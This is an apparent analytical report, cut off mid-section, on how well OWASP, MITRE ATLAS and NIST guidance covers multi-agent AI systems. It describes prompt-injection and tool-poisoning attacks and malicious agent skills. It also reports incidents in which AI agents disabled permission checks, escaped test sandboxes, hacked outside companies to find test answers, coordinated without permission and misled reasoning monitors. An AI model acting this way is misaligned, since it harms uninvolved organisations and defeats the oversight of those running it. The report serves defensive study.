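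The testers' access also limits what they can conclude. A tester who can only chat with the account agent can't plant a web page for the research agent to read. Respan advises reporting such risks as untested, because a reader may otherwise assume the system passed.

ATLAS is the most useful of the frameworks for monitoring, because it describes behaviour that analysts can look for. SP 800-53 helps them decide what to record. Its control AU-03 specifies the type of event, time, place, source, outcome and identity of whoever was involved. A log of step 5 could contain all of these details and still show only that the account agent had sent an email successfully. To trace the theft to the article, the company would also have to record where each note in memory came from and which agent requested each task.

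Auditors can use SP 800-53 most directly, because they can gather evidence that a control works. For example, they might use the account agent's credentials to try to send a dummy customer record to an unknown address, and keep the email service's refusal as proof. With the AI Risk Management Framework, they also ask who accepted the remaining risk. OWASP's lists are not compliance frameworks, as CyberSaint points out, but auditors still need the OWASP finding that led to the control, and the edition of the list it came from, to judge whether the company chose the right control.

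## How well the frameworks cover multi-agent systems

The theft of the renewal list worked because a research agent could direct an account agent that had more authority. With two agents, an engineer could spot that connection on a diagram, but some teams are now far larger. In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents reproduced it in 28.7 hours. More than 1,000 agents built a prototype operating system in eight days, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem and now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents,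 with tools for messaging each other.

These are demonstrations by companies that sell the models, and most business systems are probably much smaller. But the number of connections to check grows much faster than the number of agents, from one between two agents to 499,500 among 1,000 agents that can all reach each other.

### Authority passed down a chain

In a chain of agents, one often prepares the inputs for a tool and another runs it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) points out that the second agent may have no information about where the inputs came from, so it can't repeat the checks that the first could have made. As in the renewal theft, an outsider who influences the first agent benefits from the second agent's permissions.

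Agents can also start other agents. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model Mythos 5.1, it found that in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored, the model launched subagents with permission checks disabled while trying to finish the user's task. Still, a limit on one agent is reliable only if the platform also applies it to every agent which that agent starts.

### Trust in another agent's messages

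Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a simulated world it could not see. Four scripted "scouts" sent it partly overlapping reports, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but it could find out because false reports eventually contradicted honest ones. At higher rates of lying, the routing accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%, while that of the stronger Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

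Stronger models are evidently harder to deceive, but the listener could compare the liar with three honest scouts. In the renewal theft, the account agent had only the research agent's claim that an auditor needed the list and a note the same agent had written, and it could read nothing that would have contradicted them.

Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that making agents more suspicious can also do harm. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all had pointed to the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that together pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups running the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, worse than chance. They failed because agents kept their own facts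 to themselves or gave way to the majority. An instruction to distrust claims that only one agent makes would help against the lying scout but make this failure worse.

Making an agent's trust depend on the type of claim is safer. For example, it could accept another agent's summary of the news but look up a payment address in a record that no agent can edit.

### Shared memory and instructions that spread

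Shared memory can spread an agent's mistake or a planted note to agents that never contacted its author. Nguyen and colleagues describe how a note's origin can be lost. One agent records how it solved a problem, the system condenses many such records into general advice, and other agents then read the method as "standard approach". If an attacker planted the method, neither the wording nor the author's name gives those agents a reason to doubt it.

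An injected instruction can also ask its reader to pass it on. Suppose that an agent's messages reach k other agents, and that each of them follows and repeats the instruction with probability p. On average, each agent that repeats it adds

new agents per round = k × p

With k = 10 and p = 0.2, the number of affected agents doubles in each early round, even though each agent ignores the instruction 80% of the time. If the company lets each agent write to only four others, k × p falls to 0.8 and the instruction tends to die out. A message board that all agents read removes this protection, because in a team of 1,000, a single post could affect about 200 agents at once.

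Agents can strongly influence each other even without an outsider injecting anything, as an incident in July 2026 showed. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and organised themselves into teams without anyone prompting them to, according to Understanding AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents using exploits that other agents had shared on a message board, which made the group more capable than its individual members. The foundation knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

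### Errors that multiply and goals that collide

If ten agents work in sequence and each is right 98% of the time, the final result is right only 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰) when nobody corrects mistakes. The obvious remedy is to have other agents check the work. Three independent reviewers who each miss 10% of errors would all miss only 0.1% of them.

But copies of one model aren't independent. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. They adopted the same tactic, submitting requests many times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than these did, because they will have different backgrounds and run on different models.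 If three reviewers share a model and a context, they may all miss the error nearly 10% of the time.

Agents can also do damage by following legitimate instructions that conflict. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them, for instance by disabling their accounts. Across 120 runs per model, copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98%, sometimes after one had locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

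ATLAS has no entry for this because there is no attacker. The sabotage itself fits OWASP's Rogue Agents entry, but the entry doesn't cover the cause, since the sabotage happened because nobody had checked whether the three assignments were compatible.

### Approvals that show part of the work

A person who approves an agent's action sees only what the interface shows. In an example by Nguyen and colleagues, a user approves "Schedule follow-up emails" without learning that this sets off five tools, one of which queries 50,000 customer records. With several agents, each may show its own tools while no screen shows the whole sequence. A user could approve exporting a customer list and later approve sending an email, without seeing that the email contains the list.

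More agents also mean more requests for approval. The news site Forkast reports that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people were careless, but it suggests a habit of approving requests that an attacker could exploit. Running the agent in a sandbox cut prompts by 84%, because the agent could do more without putting anything outside the sandbox at risk.

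### Scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats

Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure how much of this existing guidance covers. Their paper is a response to CAISI's January 2026 request for information, from Crew Scaler, an organisation that was awaiting non-profit status. They worked as follows:

1. They wrote a technical description of multi-agent systems, 86 chapters long.
2. They had a generative AI model look for threats in each part of it. This produced about 1,700 candidates, which a professional with an NVIDIA certificate in agentic AI reviewed.
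3. They organised the threats into 193 main items in nine categories, such as memory poisoning, identity and trust between agents.
4. They scored 16 frameworks on every item. A framework got 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance and 3 for a direct, specific safeguard.

"Coverage" in the results is the share of threats on which a framework scored 2 or 3. The table lists the top four frameworks and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which came sixth. Some of the means can be calculated from the published shares.

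| Framework | Scored 2 or 3 | Scored 3 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic work | 65.3% | 14.5% | 1.80 |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% | 1.67 |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, from Amazon Web Services staff | 62.2% | 3.1% | 1.65 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% | 1.63 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 48.7% | under 9.8% | 1.49 to 1.58 |

The columns are related by a simple formula. Every threat earns at least one point, a score of 2 or 3 adds a second, and a score of 3 adds a third:

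mean = 1 + share scored 2 or 3 + share scored 3

For OWASP this gives 1 + 0.653 + 0.145 = 1.798, which matches the published mean. Of the 193 threats, 28 scored 3, 98 scored 2 and 67 scored 1. Nguyen and colleagues expected an average of at least 2, which a framework would reach by giving moderate guidance on every threat. OWASP scored highest and still fell short of that. Its 65.3% coverage looks better because it includes the 98 threats for which OWASP gives only indirect help. It offers a direct safeguard for only about one threat in seven.

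The 16 frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism, with a mean of 1.231. An agent may plan differently each time it gets the same request, so a system that passed a test once may fail it later. Data leakage had the next lowest mean, 1.340. By the same formula, at most 23% of the non-determinism scores and 34% of the data leakage scores can have been 2 or higher.

### Majority coverage

The paper's abstract also states that no framework "achieves majority coverage of any single category", but the paper's results contradict this. OWASP's mean score across the 19 identity and provenance threats was 2.16, so its total was 22 points above the minimum of one per threat. Each threat can add at most two points to that minimum, so OWASP must have scored 2 or 3 on at least 11 of them. By the same calculation, OWASP also covers a majority of the threats in memory poisoning, injection and the coupling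 of agents to tools, and ATLAS covers a majority in trust exploitation.

Nguyen and colleagues may have meant what they state in a figure caption, that no category's average across the 16 frameworks reaches 1.6. They treat 1.6 as the level at which most frameworks offer meaningful coverage. The highest average is 1.578, for memory poisoning. This claim is about the frameworks as a group, so it can be true even if OWASP covers most of a category by itself. However, 1.6 is only a rule of thumb. An average of 1.578 could also arise if slightly more than half the scores were 2 and very few were 3.

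### How far to trust the scores

The choice of threats probably lowered the scores. Nguyen and colleagues told the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI systems, to avoid repeating NIST publications such as the attack taxonomy and the AI Risk Management Framework. They then scored frameworks, including the AI Risk Management Framework, against the resulting list. This is a reasonable way to look for gaps, but the percentages don't show how much of a multi-agent system's total risk the guidance covers. Ordinary prompt injection, for example, has little effect on the scores because the injection category has only seven of the 193 threats, while non-determinism has 34.

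Splitting one problem into many items gives it more weight in the mean, but this doesn't explain OWASP's shortfall. Weighting all nine categories equally would raise OWASP's mean only to about 1.87, judging by the paper's averages for categories and life-cycle phases.

On a long, detailed list of threats, broad advice about access or monitoring can get many 2s because it is relevant to many of them, but it seldom gets a 3. That may be why the AI Risk Management Framework comes within about four percentage points of ATLAS on coverage, even though an engineer would find far more about attacks on agents in ATLAS.

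The threat list needed more review. Nguyen and colleagues mention domain experts, but their method section describes only one reviewer for about 1,700 machine-written candidates. Some entries have little to do with security. One, under timing and monitoring, describes customers getting different styles of answer because annotators in North America, Asia and Europe trained the agents. One of the five threats that no framework covered at all is "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", a catch-all heading that nobody could write a specific safeguard for.

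Scoring required judgement too, and neither the method nor the analysis section reports how often separate scorers agreed. OWASP's lead over the Defense Department's toolkit is only six threats, so scoring a few threats differently would erase it. The results also depend on which versions were scored. The paper cites the spring 2025 release of ATLAS, which came before MITRE added Zenity's techniques for attacking agents. Yet ATLAS got the highest score of all 16 frameworks on trust exploitation, the category closest to attacks between agents. Either the scorers used a newer version than the one they cite, or they gave generous credit for indirectly relevant material. For OWASP, the paper cites only the agentic Top 10, so the separate guide to threat modelling for multi-agent systems apparently didn't count.

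The paper is a submission to NIST that also argues for more guidance, so finding gaps helps its case. The gaps may still be real, and the work is presented as an early version. It is useful as a list of questions to ask about a design, but not as a precise measurement of coverage.

Cisco's comparison supports some of the ranking. Chang and colleagues rated both OWASP and NIST's attack taxonomy "Partial" on multi-agent systems and tools, and ATLAS "No". They agree with Nguyen and colleagues that OWASP is ahead of ATLAS but still incomplete, though the two studies disagree sharply about how much ATLAS covers. "Partial" also seems too generous for NIST's taxonomy, which has two paragraphs on agent security. The theft of the renewal list also supports placing OWASP ahead of ATLAS, since OWASP's agentic list had an entry for the delegated task and ATLAS did not.

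### Safeguards for a team of 1,000

Martin describes how Anthropic, a developer with ample resources, ran 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, to prove 60 statements, including the final theorem. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine, because a shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents. A gateway passed requests from the agents to the model, to a store of finished code and to a shared database, where the agents claimed tasks and left notes.

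The frameworks mention most of these safeguards in some form:

| Safeguard | Closest guidance |
|---|---|
| A separate sandbox for each agent, without internet access | OWASP's agentic list, under Unexpected Code Execution; SP 800-53, SC-07 Boundary Protection |
| A gateway as the only way out of the sandbox | SP 800-53, AC-04 Information Flow Enforcement |
| A classifier that checks every command and file edit before it runs | OWASP's Agent Control Standard, which provides hooks for such checks |
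| A monitor that reviews every action afterwards | OWASP's agentic list, under Rogue Agents; ATLAS, in its advice on logging |
| A program that checks each proof the agents submit | OWASP's LLM list, under Misinformation |

No human approved individual steps, and nobody could have at this scale. If each agent had used a tool only once every ten minutes, the run would have produced about 172,000 approval requests. Anthropic says it generally supervises what an agent can do rather than what it does. It has also published a script that keeps coding agents working in an endless loop with permission prompts turned off. The engineer who wrote it tells readers to run it in a container.

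The frameworks are less helpful on how good each safeguard has to be. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a classifier approves actions in place of the user. According to Forkast, it let through about 17% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A single agent may seldom attempt such an action, but if 1,000 agents each attempted one, a classifier with that error rate would let through about 170, which the sandbox would then have to contain.

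The shared database is harder to reconcile with OWASP's advice to isolate an agent's memory, because these agents could not have done the job without sharing theirs. Early attempts at the September project failed because agents lost track of the state of the work, and a platform with a shared record solved the problem. Separate sandboxes don't stop a false note in the database from reaching all 1,000 agents through the gateway.

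In this project a false note could waste time but could not make a false proof pass, because the programming language Lean checks every step. The agents also had no internet access, so no stranger could plant text for them to read. A company whose agents handle customers' emails has neither advantage. It can still copy the sandboxes and the gateway, but it has to replace the proof checker with narrower checks, such as comparing each payment with an order before sending the money. NIST's planned overlay for multi-agent systems might specify such checks.

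## Four developments and how long guidance took to cover them

Guidance nearly always follows the technology it covers, but the delay varies a great deal. For example, Anthropic used 1,000 agents on one proof before NIST had drafted its overlay for multi-agent systems. This section describes the delay for four developments since 2023: ChatGPT plugins, the Model Context Protocol, the personal agent OpenClaw, and agents that do damage without an attacker.

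The delay depends on what counts as coverage. A broad entry such as Excessive Agency may apply to a product before it exists, while a document that addresses the product by name may come a year later. The dates here mainly mark the first text that names a development or was clearly written with it in mind. Broader entries that already applied also matter, because teams could have used them.

### Plugins

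OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023 and offered them to all its paying users in May. A plugin let the chatbot use an outside service, for instance to look up flights or read a web page. Most developers would now call it a tool.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger gave the first serious demonstration in the same month as the wide release. He had ChatGPT read a web page through one plugin. The page contained instructions to fetch the user's email with a second plugin, and the model followed them. The attack didn't require hacking either plugin, because both simply carried out the model's requests.

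OWASP put Insecure Plugin Design seventh in version 1.0 of its LLM list, published in August 2023. The entry was for people who write plugins, while the Supply Chain entry covered plugins from outside suppliers. MITRE added a technique called LLM Plugin Compromise to ATLAS in October. NIST gave plugins no entry of their own, but the first edition of its attack taxonomy, published in January 2024, covered indirect prompt injection, the attack Rehberger had used.

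OpenAI shut down ChatGPT's plugins in April 2024, and OWASP dropped its plugin entry from the edition it published that November. ATLAS kept the word "plugin" until September 2025, 17 months after the shutdown.

Most of the 2023 advice is still in OWASP's lists, under other headings:

| Advice on plugins in 2023 | Closest current entries |
|---|---|
| Accept a few fixed, checked fields instead of free text | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
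| Check that the user is entitled to the action | LLM03 Excessive Agency; ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| Have the user confirm actions with serious consequences | LLM03 Excessive Agency |
| Vet plugins that someone else wrote | LLM04 Supply Chain; ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |

OWASP's 2025 text on Excessive Agency uses "extensions" as the general term and mentions that suppliers also call them tools, skills or plugins. This wording is less likely to become outdated when the popular term changes. Without it, someone who finds no entry for "plugin" in the newer lists could conclude that the risk had disappeared with the product.

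ATLAS, by contrast, renamed its existing plugin technique and kept the identifier, AML.T0053. MITRE's September 2025 release notes list AI Agent Tool Invocation as an update to the technique that was "previously LLM Plugin Compromise". A company that had filed an incident under AML.T0053 in 2023 did not have to relabel it. OWASP reassigned LLM07, the number of its plugin entry, to a different risk.

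The new ATLAS name is also more accurate. In Rehberger's demonstration, the attacker got the model to call an email plugin that worked properly, and even a perfectly written one would have handed over the same messages. The old name, "plugin compromise", suggests that the attacker breaks the plugin, which would lead a defender to look for flaws in its code. Limiting when the model may call the plugin is a better safeguard.

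### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Developers had been writing a separate connection for each combination of AI product and outside service. MCP gave them a common format, so one server could work with many products. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, which made it close to an industry standard.

When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends a list of its tools, each described in ordinary language. The agent's code puts those descriptions into the model's context so the model can choose which tool to use. This lets whoever publishes the server add text to that context before anyone has used a tool.

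The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the consequence in April 2025 by hiding instructions in the description of a harmless-looking tool, which got a coding assistant to hand over private keys from the user's computer. The company called this tool poisoning. It is a form of indirect prompt injection, but avoiding suspicious web pages and emails does not protect a user from it.

CVE-2025-6514 was a more conventional flaw. It was in mcp-remote, a small program that connects an AI product on someone's computer to an MCP server elsewhere. JFrog, a software company, disclosed it in July 2025, by which time people had downloaded the program more than 437,000 times. The attack worked as follows:

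1. A user connects to a server that an attacker controls.
2. The server asks the user to log in and supplies the address of a login page.
3. The program passes this address to the operating system without checking it properly.
4. The address contains a command, and the user's computer runs it.

The flaw had a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. It let untrusted data reach a component that runs commands, which is an old kind of mistake, and the attack didn't involve fooling a model. An ordinary software update fixed it.

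In September 2025 researchers found postmark-mcp, the package whose sixteenth version began stealing data. The line its publisher had added blind-copied an outside address on every email an agent sent. The emails still reached the right people, so users had little reason to suspect anything. The advice to update, which fixed mcp-remote, would have made matters worse here because an update had introduced the malicious line. A company could have protected itself by staying on a version it had checked, or by having its mail system refuse blind copies to unknown addresses.

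OWASP responded to MCP in stages. Its April 2025 guide to threat modelling for multi-agent systems used the protocol as a worked example. It published advice on using third-party MCP servers that autumn, and in December the agentic Top 10 covered malicious servers under its supply chain entry. MITRE added case studies of compromised MCP servers to ATLAS in January 2026. The online overview *MITRE ATLAS* dates a matching technique, Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool, to February 2026.

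In February 2026, 15 months after MCP was released, NIST named it in a concept paper by Booth and colleagues as one of the standards its agent identity project might use. NIST published the paper to get comments, and it did not explain how to run an MCP server safely.

News of the flaw in mcp-remote spread through official channels much faster. MITRE runs the CVE catalogue, and NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details to its entries, so both bodies had systems ready to record CVE-2025-6514 as soon as JFrog disclosed it. A company whose scanner used those databases could find the vulnerable program without waiting for guidance on agents. Tool poisoning, by contrast, doesn't depend on a mistake in one version of one program, so there was no single product to list and no update that would remove it. Teams had to learn about it from researchers or from the slower guidance documents.

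### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's computer. Beardslee (2026) reports in *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report* that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched it in November 2025. It became popular in late January 2026, changed its name twice within four days, and had over 145,000 stars on GitHub by early February. Stars are a kind of bookmark, so they measure interest better than use.

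Its design combined several risks that OWASP had described separately. The agent could run any command on the computer, stored passwords and keys unencrypted, and remembered earlier sessions. Anyone could also write add-ons for it, called skills, which received little vetting. Beardslee calls this an unvetted plugin ecosystem, though OWASP and MITRE had just stopped using the word "plugin".

Attackers took advantage of skills almost at once. In early February 2026 the security company Koi examined 2,857 skills in OpenClaw's public store and found that 341 were malicious. The consultancy NCC Group also found skills that gave a remote attacker command-line access to the machine running OpenClaw.

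OpenClaw's developers added automatic scans that use LLMs to look for malicious packages. According to NCC Group, the scans often couldn't distinguish detailed instructions in a skill from prompt injection and produced many false alarms. This is hard to avoid because a skill is mostly text that tells a model what to do. A legitimate skill for sorting email and a malicious one for stealing it may both instruct the agent to open every message. Users who see too many false alarms may also begin to ignore real warnings.

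On 3 February the AI security company HiddenLayer demonstrated an attack that did not require an OpenClaw skill. *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection* describes how a single visit to a web page containing a hidden instruction led OpenClaw to run a script. The script added the attacker's text to the system prompts of later sessions, which let the attacker keep sending the agent new commands.

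MITRE published its investigation on 9 February, six days after that demonstration and about two weeks after OpenClaw became popular. Its staff took incidents that other researchers had reported, matched each step to ATLAS and drew the attacks as sequences. Sundar explains that they were looking for chokepoints, techniques that attackers rely on and that defenders could block to stop several attacks at once. The full report, by MITRE (2026), contains four case studies, mitigations and seven new techniques that MITRE considered unique to OpenClaw.

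ATLAS's February release, which came out in the same month as the rapid investigation, also added Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool and Escape to Host. The first describes what the people who published malicious skills did, and it applies equally to postmark-mcp. The second covers an agent's tool breaking out of its container, which Positive Security had demonstrated on Auto-GPT in June 2023, 32 months before ATLAS added the technique. ATT&CK already had an entry for escapes from ordinary containers, which may have made the gap seem less urgent.

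OWASP had less catching up to do because its agentic Top 10 already covered poisoned components, unsafe code execution and poisoned memory. The list appeared in December 2025, a month after OpenClaw launched and before most people had heard of OpenClaw. A reader could have predicted most of what happened in February from those entries, but they didn't identify which skills to delete. MITRE's report was more useful for that immediate work because it covered attacks on a product people were running.

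NIST's work did not fit OpenClaw well. Fisher and Galluzzo's advice on agent credentials applies to OpenClaw's unencrypted keys, but it was not published until August 2026. NIST plans to start its agent identity project with agents inside companies, whereas someone who installs OpenClaw on a home computer is also the administrator and the security team.

### Agents that broke into outside systems during tests

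The fourth development, agents causing security incidents without an attacker, has no release date. In July 2025 Replit's assistant deleted a production database. In 2026 models from four large developers entered the systems of organisations unrelated to their tasks. The 2026 incidents all happened during tests of the models' hacking ability, for which the developers had switched off some of their usual safeguards.

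OpenAI (2026) first disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, adds that the agents were supposed to work separately and had set up a message board without permission. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers consider the incident the first real case of an AI system escaping its developer's control.

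The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three cases in which Claude models had entered real systems. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. Meta and Google had similar incidents. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta blaming a configuration mistake by Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Google's model entered three outside systems during a May test also run by Irregular.

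The incidents had different causes and called for different safeguards. At Anthropic, Meta and Google, somebody had left an internet connection open by mistake. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI had isolated its test environment, but the models got out by exploiting a flaw that nobody knew about. A checklist of network settings would have helped at the first three companies, while OpenAI would have needed a second barrier or faster monitoring.

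Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, withdrew much of that explanation. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but the models had seen plenty of evidence that the systems were real. Its investigators concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and pursued the task despite the risk of harm. The models had not tried to hide what they did, and they had no goal beyond the exercise.

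The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the original record and changed the evidence it was given. Clearer evidence that the environment was real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models always correctly stated first that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may not apply to real systems.

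Google viewed its own incidents more favourably. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), it said the model had acted appropriately because it withdrew each time it realised that the target was real. But stopping in a real incident is weak evidence of what the model would do next time. An internal Anthropic model also stopped its attack once it realised where it was, but when investigators re-ran it from earlier points, it continued in most of the runs.

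Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the UK AI Security Institute also saw this behaviour when it deliberately gave agents internet access. The institute found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, but no resulting harm. The figure doesn't apply to products on sale, because the institute had removed some safeguards to see what the models could do.

### Where these cases fit

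An agent that breaks into a company without instructions from an attacker is hard to classify in a framework about attackers. The classification also depends on which company is making it, because OpenAI had to explain its own system's behaviour, while Hugging Face had to deal with an intruder.

| Framework | The developer running the agent | The company it entered |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's lists | Rogue Agents; Excessive Agency | Little, since the lists concern a company's own AI |
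| ATLAS | No entry without an adversary | Little, unless the target was an AI system |
| ATT&CK | No entry without an adversary | Existing techniques, such as guessing passwords or using stolen ones |
| NIST's attack taxonomy | No attacker whose goal it could classify | Little, unless the target was an AI system |
| SP 800-53 | SC-07 Boundary Protection; AC-06 Least Privilege | The same access controls as against a human intruder |

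Victims have more guidance than their column suggests. Someone defending a network can use ATT&CK to describe what an intruder did without knowing whether it was a person, a criminal's AI agent or a test gone wrong. Using strong passwords and quickly removing leaked credentials also work against all three.

The guidance covers less of what the developer needs. OWASP's Rogue Agents entry describes the behaviour, and its advice on outside monitoring and shutdown applies directly. But some of the measures that would address the cause fall outside the scope of a framework about attackers. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in its test had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. In Anthropic's January incident, the model broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task. A test that lets agents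 report that a task is impossible, without penalising them for it, might prevent some of this behaviour. Developers would have to make that change in how they design tasks and train models, since it can't be made with account or network controls.

Companies had raised the classification problem before these incidents became public. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the answers to CAISI's request for information. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the definitions of an incident in federal law and in SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response, don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The legal definition partly depends on whether someone acted "without lawful authority". An agent usually has authority to use its tools but lacks permission for a particular use of them. The definition also includes violations of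 security policy, which would cover some of these cases, but only if the agent broke a written policy.

### NIST's publication on uninstructed agents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. The publication introduces the term "SI control incident" (SI is the government's new term for AI). National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the term means an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that get around limits, including implicit ones, on its task or on human oversight. Unlike the computer system targeted in an ordinary security incident, the AI system is the source of the incident.

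An action counts as uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The agencies therefore exclude anything a prompt injection caused. If a stranger's email gets the inbox agent to forward private messages, the agent has followed an adversary's instruction.

Separating the two helps investigators, who look for the hostile text and its route after a prompt injection but have to examine the model, its training and the task after an uninstructed action. They may not know the cause when they detect the incident, however. The first steps in both cases are to stop the agent, revoke its credentials and keep the logs, so making staff classify the incident before acting would delay the response.

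The definition is easier to apply to some of the summer's cases than to others. OpenAI's models clearly broke through a restriction. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was told to attack a fictional company and attacked a real one with a similar name. Anthropic's instructions didn't list which systems were in scope, so one could argue that the model did roughly what it was told. But the definition includes implicit limits, so it probably covers this case too, since nobody running such a test wants the model to attack an uninvolved company. The agencies' examples also include an agent exploiting a weakness caused by human error, such as a connection left open.

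Messages between agents are a harder case. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because it recognised an action as unauthorised. Another agent then messaged it to go ahead. The second agent was neither the operator nor, in the usual sense, an adversary. The definition allows for several agents acting together, so the group's behaviour counts as uninstructed even if one agent was following another's orders.

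The ten practices cover incidents from preparation to reporting. Before a test, operators should give agents only the access they need, send all network traffic through a monitored gateway and allow traffic only to approved addresses. They should expect agents to find any mistakes in these arrangements. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that a test should start, or resume after an incident, only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

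To detect trouble, operators should define what each agent may do and watch for anything else. They can also plant canaries, decoys that an agent should not be able to reach and that raise an alarm if it does. The agencies also want operators to attack their own monitors, because a model's output may be designed to mislead them. Anthropic's experience supports this. When it tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated references to a simulation led them to conclude that no real harm was taking place. A monitor that also checked where the traffic went would have had evidence that didn't depend on what the model wrote.

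After an incident, operators should preserve the model and its environment for investigators, then rebuild from versions they know to be sound. They should also check that the improved safeguards would have caught the original behaviour, for instance by replaying it.

The agencies also ask for reports of near-misses. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how important these observations were, and they let the tests resume after repairs. The intrusion into Hugging Face followed within days. A shared definition of a near-miss would have given the first team a reason to report what it saw, though it might not have changed the decision to resume the tests.

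MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST intends to update SP 800-61 and may split it in two, with one part on attacks against AI systems and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. That would extend the idea beyond developers' laboratories to companies that use agents. The October practices can apply to those companies, but the agencies wrote them mainly for people who train and test advanced models.

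### The criticism that victims come last

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the NIST publication leaves the victims of such agents dangerously exposed. Parnes is an executive at Mitiga, which sells incident response, so he has a commercial interest in victims' needs.

The agencies' eighth practice asks operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties used only as a stepping stone. It also asks operators to share a timeline and records of the agent's actions with the victims' own investigators. This could be very useful, because victims of human attackers almost never see the attacker's notes.

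But nearly everything in the publication depends on the operator, who has to discover the incident first. Anthropic's earliest case took place in January 2026, and the company identified it in August. Google's were in May, and Rediff reports that Irregular told Google about them only in late July. Google informed the three companies but said nothing publicly until journalists asked in September, because it thought the incidents didn't warrant disclosure. Hugging Face detected its intruder without help and had reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

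Parnes's criticism is therefore a fair description of what is missing. The practices are voluntary, and they don't help a company that finds an unexplained intruder work out whether it belongs to somebody's test or whom to call. The definition doesn't help such a company much either, since only the operator can see the agent's instructions. Operators could make their tests easier to identify by having the gateway add a contact address to all test traffic. This would have helped the companies that Google's model entered, provided the open connection ran through the gateway. Traffic from an agent that found another way out, as OpenAI's did, would not have the address.

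For now, a victim's best guidance is ordinary incident response guidance such as SP 800-61, which covers containing an intrusion and recovering from it, whoever or whatever caused it. It doesn't give the victim access to the operator's evidence, and only a law or a contract could require the operator to hand that over within a fixed time. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

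### The delays compared

The table shows the months from the first serious incident or demonstration to each body's first specific text. Counting from the release would add two months for plugins and five for MCP. The starting point matters most for agents acting without an attacker. NIST took 15 months counting from the Replit database deletion, but less than three counting from OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026.

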